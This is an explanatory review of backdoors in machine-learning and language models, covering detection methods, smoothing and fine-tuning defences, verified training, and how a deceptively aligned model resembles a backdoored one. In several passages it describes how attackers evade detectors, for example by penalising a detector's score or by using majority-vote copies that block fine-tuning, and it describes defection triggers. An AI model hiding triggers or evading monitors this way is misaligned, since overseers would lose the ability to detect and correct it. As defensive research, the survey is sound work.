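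Suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves and all applications are equally likely. A random application reaches a particular leaf that lies 30 questions deep with probability 2⁻³⁰. There are at most 1,000 such leaves, and deeper ones are even harder to reach, so a random application goes 30 or more questions deep with probability at most

1,000 × 2⁻³⁰ ≈ 0.00000093

A bank that rejected every application at that depth would wrongly reject fewer than one in a million honest customers.

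A trigger x\*, by contrast, has to go deep in the backdoored tree. Suppose x\* reaches its leaf after k questions in the original tree and k\* questions in the backdoored one. Any application that matches x\* on all of those bits follows the same two paths, so the trees disagree on it too. Such applications make up at least 2^−(k + k\*) of the total, and the rules allow the trees to disagree on a share of at most ε. If ε is 10⁻¹⁸, then k + k\* must be at least 60. Since x\* is a random application, the original tree almost certainly handles it in fewer than 30 questions. The backdoored tree must then use more than 30, so the bank rejects x\*.

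This check gets easier as a trigger gets rarer, because a rarer trigger needs a longer path, whereas testing gets harder. The check can miss more common triggers, because their paths may look ordinary. For example, when ε is one in a million, k + k\* only has to be 20. If ε is below 10⁻¹⁰, a bank that accepts a 1% risk of error can lower the cut-off to 17 questions.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the model reaches its answer and never runs the model on any other input. It takes about as long as a single loan decision. The proof assumes that the bits of an application are uniformly random, which real incomes and addresses are not. The researchers suspect that something similar works for other functions made of flat pieces.

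This is encouraging for interpretability as a monitor. The bank needs only a measure of how unusual the model's handling of one input is, and a reason why a trigger must score high on it. It doesn't have to understand the whole tree or prove anything about applications that nobody has submitted. For decision trees, the reason is a short proof, but Read's formula shows that such a measure can fail for another kind of model.

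### Monitors for language models

Researchers have tried to build monitors of this kind for neural networks, an approach called "mechanistic anomaly detection". The aim is to flag an output that the model produced in an unusual way, even if nobody can describe what was unusual. Sharkey and colleagues point out that current tools, such as sparse autoencoders, identify which features are active on an input but not which mechanisms, because the network's parameters implement the mechanisms.

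Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a wide range of detectors on two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned one group of names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned another. They fitted the detectors only on easy questions with names from the first group, then checked whether the detectors could pick out the faulty reasoning on harder questions with new names.

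The standard score for such detectors is AUROC, the probability that an anomalous input gets a higher suspicion score than a normal one. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. On arithmetic, the average across detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On the five other kinds of question, the averages for Llama were between 0.42 and 0.53. Llama had not properly learned to behave differently on three of those five, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so on the other two, city populations and sentiment, but the detectors did no better there.

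Features that are easier to interpret did not help much. One detector counted the sparse-autoencoder features that were active on a test input but on none of the trusted inputs. Its results had a 0.99 correlation with those of a plain statistical distance between activations. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, and that high-stakes uses will probably need better methods.

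*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests a suspect input by perturbing the model's weights instead of examining its activations. The method makes many small random changes to the weights and records how much each one disturbs the model's answers to the suspect input and to a set of trusted inputs. If two inputs rely on the same mechanisms, their disturbances should be correlated. A trigger relies on mechanisms that the trusted inputs do not use, so its disturbances should follow a different pattern. This is a practical method related to the defence that draws a random function from the model's neighbourhood.

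The table compares its AUROC with the best of four activation-based detectors. In each case the backdoor made the model reply with a fixed hostile sentence.

| What triggers the backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A fixed tag in the prompt (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| A biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
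| A trigger in a model also trained to hide it from activation-based detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last two rows are the most impressive, because the trigger in one depends on meaning and the attacker in the other was trying to evade detection, though by a different kind of detector. Keenan and colleagues did not test a model trained to defeat their own method, and none of their backdoors was cryptographic. Their method is efficient, so Theorem 5.5 applies to it as well.

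The results were more mixed on image classifiers. Keenan and colleagues rate a defence 0.5 if it does nothing and 1 if it is perfect. When attackers had poisoned 5% of the training data, the method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best alternative. At 0.1%, it averaged 0.63 against 0.59. Some of that drop may be because so little poison plants a weaker backdoor, which leaves less to prevent. The ratings are also somewhat generous, because each run-time detector was given the alarm threshold that produced its best rating, which a bank without known triggers could not find.

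Choosing a threshold is a serious problem when triggers are rare. Keenan and colleagues suggest, as one option, allowing false alarms on 5% of trusted inputs. If one application in a million is a trigger, the bank would investigate about 50,000 honest customers for each guilty one. Keenan and colleagues propose using a monitor that needs less compute to pick out candidates and their own to confirm them, partly because their method needs many runs of the model for each input. Two monitors with independent 5% error rates would still leave 2,500 false alarms for each trigger. The depth check on decision trees does far better because its proof covers the extreme tail, which no experiment on a few thousand prompts can measure.

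### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

A run-time monitor gives no warning until a trigger arrives, but a developer may want to know beforehand how likely that is. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a hypothetical model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random testing today would never reveal the problem, and Hilton argues that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising.

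Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on language models with one, two and four layers, using eight simple sources of random text. For each source, they picked 256 words or word fragments that the model would output with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

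One group of methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that produce the rare output. Another method recorded the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and split each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, so 1,000 real activations would yield a million artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat random sampling.

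But importance sampling only works if the search succeeds. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit output, but treating the outputs as random gives an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that output. Similarly, a search for the signature backdoor's triggers would give an estimate of zero, but someone who understood the verification circuit could calculate roughly how often a random input would pass it.

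The ranking of the methods depends on how one scores them. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real auditor would not know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest outputs, the importance-sampling methods often found no examples and returned zero. The recombination method never did this, but it overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest outputs.

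Parulekar and Liu add a method that approaches the rare output in stages. It starts from typical activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the output, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. Nine stages that each keep a tenth of the activations would give an estimate of one in a billion. These estimates were centred closer to the truth than the recombination method's, but were more scattered. The recombination method is still the better choice if underestimating a risk is much worse than overestimating it, because it errs towards overestimation.

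ARC has since gone further with networks whose weights are all random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works without running the network on any inputs. It starts with a mathematical description of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes the distribution's averages, correlations and some finer details of its shape. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the calculation took about as much compute as 5,695 random tests. Testing on that scale is useless for events much rarer than one in 5,695, but the calculation was off by less than 30% for events a hundred times rarer. It beat every alternative the paper tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

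The theorems on static detection limit this kind of estimator, as they do any efficient method, but it might still work on models that nobody built to evade it.

So far the method has good guarantees only for random networks. Training gives the weights a structure that it does not take into account, and an attacker can choose weights that make its estimates wrong. Wu and colleagues think that estimates for such networks will probably require a record of the training, or of how the attacker chose the weights, but Snoogle would be unlikely to share a record that contained its key.

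## Preventing or removing a backdoor without detecting it

The undetectability theorems limit procedures that distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. A bank can instead treat every model it buys as suspect and change how it runs the model, train it further, or control how Snoogle trains it. None of these measures requires knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

### Averaging over noisy copies of the input

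One such defence is smoothing. The bank makes many copies of each application, adds random noise to every number in each copy, runs the model on all the copies and averages the outputs. The noise can break a delicate trigger, such as the image signatures of Ngo and colleagues, which a single wrong pixel disabled.

Smoothing can also work on more robust triggers. If the trigger changes an application only slightly compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the original and triggered versions have almost the same distribution. The model's average outputs over the two sets must therefore be close, whatever backdoor it contains.

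Theorem 7.1 of Goldwasser and colleagues puts numbers on this. Let h be the supplied model, with outputs between −1 and 1, and let h̃ be the smoothed version. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and d the number of inputs. For any two inputs x and x′,

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) × ‖x − x′‖

error of h̃ ≤ error of h + 2Lσ√d

Here e is about 2.718, and "error" means the average distance from the correct output. Changing the input by a distance r changes the correct output by at most Lr. The first line holds for every model. The second assumes this limit and inputs spread evenly over some region, but a bank that doubts those assumptions can measure the smoothed model's error on held-out data.

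More noise gives more protection but less accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with settings that depend on d. For d = 10,000, their settings are L = 0.001 and σ = 0.5. If the original error is 0.05, the error bound rises to 0.05 + 2 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.15. Any change to the input shorter than 0.5/(4e√2), or about 0.03, moves the output by at most 1/4.

The key of the Fourier-feature backdoor is always longer than 2, so this guarantee falls far short of covering it. Part of the gap comes from a loose constant in the theorem, and calculating the overlap of the two clouds directly raises 0.03 to about 0.16. Even then, the bank would need σ ≈ 6.4 to cover a key of length 2, which would make the error bound about 1.3, higher than the error of at most 1 from a model that always output 0.

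The assumption about L is also very strong. If every input lies between 0 and 1, no two applications are more than 100 apart, so the correct output varies by at most 0.1 over all possible applications. The bank could give every applicant the same score and be off by at most 0.05, which would be as accurate as the model it bought.

Goldwasser and colleagues correctly conclude from the same settings that the number of bits an attacker must flip grows at least as fast as √d, but the constant multiplying √d is small. At d = 10,000, the theorem guarantees protection against only about a thousandth of a bit flip, or a fortieth with the better constant, so it doesn't rule out a trigger that flips one bit.

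Similarly, if Snoogle spreads the Fourier key over d^(1/3) inputs, the key's length grows more slowly than the distance smoothing protects. The protected distance eventually exceeds the key's length, but only when the model has about 10²⁵ inputs. If Snoogle spreads the key over √d inputs, the two grow at the same rate and the protected distance never exceeds the key's length. An asymptotic guarantee can therefore be true without protecting any model that anyone will build.

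The computation needed to run the method also has a large constant factor. Goldwasser and colleagues call the method extremely efficient, and the number of noisy copies does not depend on d, but by their formula the bank needs about 152,000 copies to get within 0.01 of the true average with 99.9% probability, or about 1,500 to get within 0.1.

These are only lower limits, so smoothing may protect better in practice. But a supplier who knows the bank's noise level can plan for it. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the signature backdoor would survive moderate noise if it used an error-correcting code, which makes a message recoverable after some of its bits have changed.

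### Working out the answer from random inputs

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that smoothing gives similar inputs similar answers, but not necessarily correct ones. If Snoogle makes the model wrong on a favoured customer's application and everything near it, the noisy copies of that application will all get the wrong answer too. The model's overall accuracy barely changes because the affected region is such a small share of all applications.

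One proposed defence is to ignore the model's answer to the suspect input and reconstruct it from answers to random inputs. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15% of problems, perhaps including 37 + 45. To find that sum, we pick a random number, such as 80, and have the program compute 37 + 80, which is 17 modulo 100, then 45 − 80, which is 65, and finally 17 + 65, which is 82. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 37 + 45 wrong.

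This works because sums are related in a known way. For a machine-learning model, the defender needs a similar relation between the correct answers to different inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore make assumptions about the correct answers, which Snoogle does not control. Their only assumption about the supplied model is that it is accurate on average, which the bank can test.

The simplest case is a linear function of n numbers, with inputs spread evenly over a convex region (one with no dents or holes). To find the answer for an input x\*, the defender picks two random points on a line through x\*, chosen so that each point on its own is evenly distributed over the region. The supplied model is probably accurate at both points, because it is accurate on nearly all inputs. The defender uses the model's answers at the two points to calculate the value at x\* by linear extrapolation,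 repeats this with new points, and takes the median of the results.

Suppose the two points are at distances 0.9 and 1.0 from x\*, and the model outputs 0.50 and 0.51. The output rises by 0.01 for every 0.1 of distance, so the line through them predicts 0.41 at x\*. But if each output can be off by 0.001, the prediction can be off by 0.019, because the points are close together and x\* is far from both.

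This problem grows with n, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional region is close to its boundary. A random point in a ball centred on x\* has only a 2⁻ⁿ chance of being less than halfway to the boundary. The theorem allows errors to grow by a factor of 20n, so when n = 1,000, a defender who wants answers accurate to within 0.1 needs a supplied model that is accurate to within 0.000005 on nearly all inputs.

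Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call this local mitigation because it corrects one answer at a time, whereas global mitigation produces a whole new model. Their global method covers functions whose input bits are written as +1 and −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which is the product of a chosen set of the bits. The method works if every non-zero weight in the correct function is large.

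Suppose all the non-zero weights in the correct function are at least 0.1 in size, and the supplied model's average squared error is at most 0.0016. If inputs are uniformly distributed, each weight in the supplied model is within 0.04 of the correct one. The parities that belong in the function therefore have weights of at least 0.06 in size in the supplied model, and all the others have at most 0.04. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm can efficiently find the parities with large weights by querying the model. The defender then estimates their correct weights from fresh labelled data and discards the supplied model. Snoogle can't influence the result, because any model this accurate leads to the same list of parities.

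The table summarises the cases. In all of them, the defender only runs the supplied model and never reads its weights.

| Correct function | Output | What the defender needs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits, with only large parity weights | A new model | Queries and labelled data | Statistically almost identical to a clean model |
| Linear | One answer | Queries only | Within δ of the clean answer, if the supplied model is usually within δ/(20n) |
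| Linear, with harmless random noise in the labels | One answer | Queries and labelled data | Correct on average, with errors growing by about n^0.9 |
| Polynomial of degree k | One answer | Queries only | Within δ, with errors growing by up to a constant times nk², raised to the power k |

The local guarantees hold for every input x\*, including one that Snoogle chooses, except with negligible probability. These worst-case guarantees don't require the defender to understand the model. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the trigger had to be chosen at random. Here Snoogle may choose it, because the defender never relies on the model's answer at that input. However, the defender has to know what kind of function gives the correct answers.

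A defender who knows that much might ignore Snoogle's model and train a new one, so mitigation is useful only if it takes less data or computation than training. Learning a linear function takes a number of labelled examples that grows with n, whereas the basic local method needs none. The global method can save even more. For decision trees of depth 10 on 1,024 bits, a standard learning algorithm takes roughly 1,024¹⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ steps, while mitigation takes polynomial time. But this works only if Snoogle's model is wrong on at most about one input in a million, ignoring constants.

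These results show that a backdoor can be impossible to detect and still possible to remove. They are far from applying to language models, since nobody knows a simple formula that relates the correct reply to one prompt to the correct replies to random prompts. The assumption that inputs are evenly distributed is also unrealistic for loan applications. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their work preliminary evidence. They don't describe in general which problems allow mitigation, but they show that mitigation always requires some assumption about the population.

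### Why further training may not help

The bank could also fine-tune the supplied model, which means training it a little longer on the bank's own data, and hope that this damages any backdoor. The usual training method is gradient descent, which calculates how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly while the others stayed fixed, and then moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error.

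This leaves most versions of the signature backdoor intact. The verification circuit outputs "reject" on every input the bank can produce, and with common types of unit, small changes to the circuit's weights don't change that output. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, so gradient descent doesn't move them, even as it improves the rest of the network.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a more general result, which applies to any network whose output is 0 or 1. Snoogle can place three identical copies of the network side by side and add a final unit that outputs their majority vote. The new network gives the same answers as the original. If one weight in one copy changes, only that copy's vote can change, and the other two outvote it. Small changes to the final unit's weights have no effect either. The unit outputs 1 if the votes add up to at least 1.5, but identical copies always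 give a total of 0 or 3, so any threshold between those values would give the same result. Since no small change to a single weight affects any output, every gradient is zero, and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged whatever data the bank uses.

The proof relies on the fact that each component of the gradient measures the effect of changing one weight alone. Changing two copies together could change the majority, but the gradient does not capture this. An attentive bank would notice the trick, though, because fine-tuning would leave the weights unchanged and teach the model nothing new. An inspector could also easily find three identical copies. The signature circuit is more worrying because the rest of the network trains normally.

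The Fourier-feature backdoor survives retraining of the output layer because its key works with any output weights. To remove it, the bank would have to change the hidden layer, which the standard procedure leaves unchanged.

Choudhary and colleagues tested fine-tuning on their backdoored image classifiers. They retrained the final, fully connected layers for 20 passes over a few hundred clean images, about 1% of the number in the original training set. The table shows how often the trigger worked before and after fine-tuning.

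| Network | CIFAR-10 (objects) | SVHN (house numbers) | GTSRB (traffic signs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 99.5% → over 99% | 75.5% → 71.1% | 75.0% → 4.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5% → 40.3% | 80.4% → 3.1% | 60.8% → 21.9% |
| Vision Transformer | 99.6% → over 99% | 95.5% → 63.6% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

Fine-tuning nearly removed the backdoor in two of the nine cases and had almost no effect in three. The type of network does not predict the result, since the ConvNet kept its backdoor on CIFAR-10 and lost it on traffic signs. More data or more training might work better. But a bank without the trigger can't measure the attack's success, so it would not know how well fine-tuning had worked.

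Accuracy recovered much faster. The ConvNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after one pass over the images, close to the original 80.2%, while its backdoor still worked almost every time. Choudhary and colleagues warn that this recovery creates a false sense of security. It also removes evidence of tampering by reversing most of the drop in accuracy.

### Controlling the random numbers

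The bank could prevent Snoogle from planting a backdoor. A supplier can use cryptography to prove that it ran an agreed computation correctly, and the customer can check the proof much faster than it could repeat the computation. If Snoogle had to prove that it trained the model as agreed, it could not add a signature circuit or edit the weights afterwards.

Such a proof would not by itself stop the Fourier-feature attack, because that attack tampers only with the random numbers. If Snoogle can choose those numbers, it can produce a valid proof for the backdoored model too. Publishing the numbers doesn't help, because the proof of undetectability holds even for an auditor who sees them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies.

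- The bank supplies the random numbers as part of the input. It could send a short random seed and specify a public generator that expands the seed into all the numbers the training needs. For a Fourier-feature network, the bank could then recompute the hidden weights and compare them with the delivered ones, with no need for a cryptographic proof.
- Snoogle proves that it sampled the numbers correctly. Even a seed of Snoogle's own choosing would leave it little room to cheat if the generator is fixed. In a network with 1,200 hidden units, a random table of weights fits a given key to within 0.001 at every unit with probability about (1/500)¹²⁰⁰, or 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁵⁹. With 64 inputs, a 128-bit seed and a key of ten 64-bit numbers, Snoogle has only about 2⁸⁰⁵ combinations to try. If the generator's output behaves like real randomness, almost certainly none of them works.
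- Several servers generate the numbers together. Each one picks a random string and publishes a commitment, which fixes the string without revealing it. Then they all reveal their strings and combine them, for example by adding the bits modulo 2. The result is random if at least one server is honest, because the others had to fix their strings before seeing the honest one.

These remedies have to cover every random choice in training, including the initial weights and the order of the examples. They also work only if the bank and Snoogle have agreed on a training procedure in advance, so that Snoogle supplies only computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this second limitation more serious and leave cases without such an agreement to future work.

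Many customers hire a supplier for its expertise. Snoogle may choose the network's design, the data and the training method, and the bank may not be able to judge those choices. Snoogle could design a procedure that produces a backdoor, follow it exactly and prove that it had followed the procedure. For instance, it could include the signature circuit in the design and describe the circuit as a way to prove ownership. The proof would be correct but would not show whether the procedure was safe.

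A bank that can fix everything except the data is in a better position, because Snoogle would then have to rely on poisoned examples. If Snoogle poisoned only the labels, Kaneko's argument would limit it to triggers that the bank could also learn.

### How far verified training has come

Proving that a model was trained correctly is much harder than proving that it gave a certain answer. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training runs for a long time, carries its state from step to step and often uses randomness. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), most early work covered simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, one system took 16.7 seconds to prove a computation that took 1.5 seconds to run. Checking the proof took 1.2 seconds, so it saved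 the customer hardly any time compared with running the computation.

Proving the training of larger networks takes far longer. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. They consider it impractical with current techniques to prove every step of a large language model's training.

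Researchers have made more progress with low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's existing weights and trains a small set of extra ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, depending on the number of extra weights. A run of 10,000 steps would take two to four days to prove, but a laptop can check the final proof in about 0.2 seconds.

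*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews a system that handles models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The system takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove a fine-tuning step on one data-centre graphics processor, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A run of 10,000 steps would need two to four weeks of proving, compared with less than an hour of computing. Proving is slow partly because the proof has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a single step uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one processor only because the system handles the layers one at a time.

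This is fast enough for some fine-tuning jobs, but it doesn't protect a bank from a backdoor in the frozen weights. The proof shows only that Snoogle trained the extra weights correctly on top of a particular base model, so it is still valid if that base model already had a backdoor. To rule this out, Snoogle would also have to prove that the base model was trained correctly. If that proof also took a thousand times as long as the training, proving a one-month run would keep the same computers busy for 83 years.

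Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving something weaker. The trainer first commits to the finished weights, and the auditor then chooses test texts, so the trainer cannot tailor the model to them. The trainer then proves what score the committed model gets on those texts, without revealing the weights. For models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 41 to 131 seconds, however long the training had lasted. The proof verifies a test result, although Liang and colleagues call it a proof of training. A model with a rarely triggered backdoor would pass this test as easily as any other.

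Other ways to check a training run need less computation but rely on different assumptions. Xia and colleagues describe trusted hardware, which is fast but requires the customer to trust the chip's manufacturer. Alternatively, several providers can run the same training, with a referee to settle any disagreement. Only one provider has to be honest, as long as the computation gives identical results on different machines. Using two providers takes roughly twice the computation of ordinary training, instead of a thousand times as much. The random numbers must still come from a source Snoogle doesn't control, because an honest second provider that used Snoogle's numbers would reproduce the backdoored model exactly.

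## Weaker attackers, and models with no attacker

Snoogle can hide a backdoor from people who read the weights because it chooses the random numbers or edits the model, and then keeps the key. Many attackers can't choose the random numbers or edit the model. For example, someone who posts documents on the web, hoping a developer will train on them, controls only a small part of the data. An honest developer training its own model may have no attacker to worry about, but the model could still behave badly on inputs nobody tried.

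### Attackers who can only add data

An attacker who works only through the labels on training examples can install only trigger rules that a defender could also learn. Kaneko proved this and also tested it on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker kept a secret list of 16 weights. An input was a trigger if the weighted sum of its numbers, modulo 1,024, was at least 512. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so the secret was which position to look at. In the hard version, all the weights were random, and finding them is a problem closely related to LWE.

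With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the models learned the easy rule and could tell new triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy. A defender who trained the same base models on as many labelled examples reached 85–93%. On the hard rule, attacker and defender both scored 48–51%, which is about chance. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but could not classify new ones. Keeping the weights secret gave the attacker no advantage in either version. However, the experiment only shows what ordinary training can't learn, and a specialised lattice algorithm might do better because there were only 16 weights.

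The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, but a bank usually has none before an attack. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing search method to propose likely triggers and labelled them by watching how the backdoored model responded. The backdoors required up to ten secret strings to appear together. When a backdoor required one or two strings, these labels were as useful as correct ones. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

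The proof also doesn't cover attackers who choose both the labels and the poisoned inputs, and who use the inputs to carry information about a key. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that achieves cryptographic hardness this way.

### What poisoned training leaves behind

Backdoors learned from data tend to be much less precise than a signature check. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", language models that behave well until a fixed trigger appears. They found that these models respond to approximate triggers. In one model with 270 million parameters, just one of the trigger's five tokens (words or word fragments) set off the backdoor about half the time. The models also memorise their poisoned training examples unusually well and will often repeat them, trigger included.

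The team, from Microsoft, used these weaknesses to build a scanner that needs no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for generating text. Some of the output is memorised training data.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this output, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
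3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores how the model reacts.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

Leaving out some correction terms, the score in step 3 is

γ × (attention from the prompt to the candidate) + δ × (uncertainty of the reply) + ζ × (log-likelihood of the normal reply)

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A real trigger should score low on all three. The model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, becomes more certain of what to write, and abandons its usual reply.

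The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also outperformed two earlier scanners on the fixed-sentence backdoors in every model family where the team compared them. When it failed, either step 2 had missed the trigger or step 3 had ranked it too low.

These are good results, but the 41 models all had the same trigger and hostile sentence, so they are weak evidence of how the scanner would do on other backdoors. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass 13 in a row about 5% of the time. The last step also needs a test for the bad behaviour, and the team used one for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so a backdoor that did something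 else might need a third. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore approximate triggers, and that they focused on fixed triggers rather than ones that depend on context.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to examine a suspect fine-tuned model without the risk of running it. This requires its base model and about five clean fine-tunes of the same base. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary.

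On its own, this measurement is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the model is learning. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in the clean fine-tunes:

z = (score in the suspect − average score in clean fine-tunes) / standard deviation in clean fine-tunes

The method discards punctuation and short fragments, then returns the token with the highest z. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

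Khilar then tried to defeat the method. The table shows how often its top answer was part of the trigger.

| How the attacker trained the model | Successes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 14 of 14 |
| Froze the early layers that the method reads | 12 of 14 |
| Froze those layers, then retrained them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Froze more layers than the method reads, then filled them with other changes | 0 of 16 |
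| Penalised the method's own score during training | 0 of 8 |

After the last attack, the backdoor still worked every time and the model was as accurate as before. Some evidence remained in the weights. In all eight models, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places that the method reads, but another token had a higher score elsewhere. A better rule for combining the scores might catch this attack, but an attacker could then penalise detection by that rule too. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted proofs of undetectability to end this back-and-forth between attackers and defenders.

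Khilar's two main models have only a few hundred million parameters, and other methods that read weights have become less reliable on larger models. Khilar cites a detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Khilar's method also finds something that accompanies the backdoor without causing it. Restoring every weight the method reads to its original value left the backdoor working 97% of the time.

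None of this contradicts the undetectability theorems. Khilar points out that the theorems limit any method for finding triggers, because an auditor can detect the backdoor by testing a suspected trigger. But the theorems assume an attacker who constructs the weights. Khilar slightly overstates the connection to Kaneko's argument by presenting the result as an example of it. Kaneko's defender has labelled triggers and Khilar's has none, so Kaneko's proof gives no reason to expect the weights alone to reveal anything.

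### Triggers with a meaning

A trigger can also be a fact or a situation, such as the year being 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internals when they already knew the bad behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

An auditor who can't find a backdoor's exact trigger may still benefit from knowing roughly what it is about. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can provide this information. For a sleeper agent whose trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, the method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of its suggestions set off the backdoor, but they would give an auditor a topic to investigate.

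An auditor can also miss a backdoor by looking for the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces a harmless backdoor that Gaperon-8B's developers planted during the model's initial training. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Attention heads in the first 10–20% of the layers recognise the phrase, and the last layer turns the resulting signal into French words. In between, the signal travels separately from the features the model normally uses to represent languages, so an auditor who searched the middle layers for signs of French would find nothing.

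### Training in the role of attacker

In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training because it reasons that it is being trained, and behaves differently once it judges that it is not. ARC compares this to a backdoor, and the table sets out the analogy.

| Backdoor game | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Original function f | A robustly aligned model, which also behaves well outside training |
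| Backdoored function f\* | A deceptively aligned model |
| Trigger x\* | A "defection trigger", an input with clues that training is over |
| Attacker | The training process |
| Attacker's key | Perhaps a record of the training |

At first the analogy seems to favour the defender. A defender with unlimited computation can win Christiano and colleagues' game if the two functions disagree rarely enough. For neural networks, this means disagreeing on a share of inputs well below one over the number of parameters. ARC assumes that developers increase training data in proportion to model size. Suppose a model has a billion parameters and trains on a billion inputs. If one input in a million were a defection trigger, about a thousand triggers would appear in training, and training would correct the bad behaviour. Deception could survive only if its triggers were much rarer, and the defender can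 catch triggers that rare.

ARC doubts that this reassurance carries over, because real training differs from the game in two ways. In the game, an adversary builds the backdoored function and the trigger is chosen at random. An honest developer's training process isn't designed to hide anything, so treating it as an adversary may be far too pessimistic. But the trigger also isn't random, because the model's own reasoning determines which inputs count as evidence that training is over. This could make the defender's task harder than in the game.

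The defender's best strategy in the game is to relearn the model. This works because nothing in the relearned model's training data would lead it to reproduce an exception missing from that data. But a deceptive model's answers to random inputs are all examples of good behaviour, as was the original training data. If that data produced a deceptive model once, similar data could do so again. The relearned model might then give the same bad answer in response to the same clues, and the defender would see no disagreement between the two models.

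The game's other defence compares a function with a random nearby one, and relies on the backdoored function being stranger than its neighbours. A deceptive model may not be stranger than its neighbours. ARC says many methods that favour simple or general solutions might favour deception, because planning towards a goal is a more general strategy than a long list of separate habits.

Smoothing, which averages a model's outputs over noisy copies of the input, helps when the trigger is a small change to an ordinary input. But a defection trigger need not be small or fragile. Suppose a model defects when a message contains strong evidence that it is now running a real company's servers. A few random spelling mistakes would leave that evidence in every noisy copy, so averaging would preserve the bad answer.

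### Can ordinary training hide a trigger?

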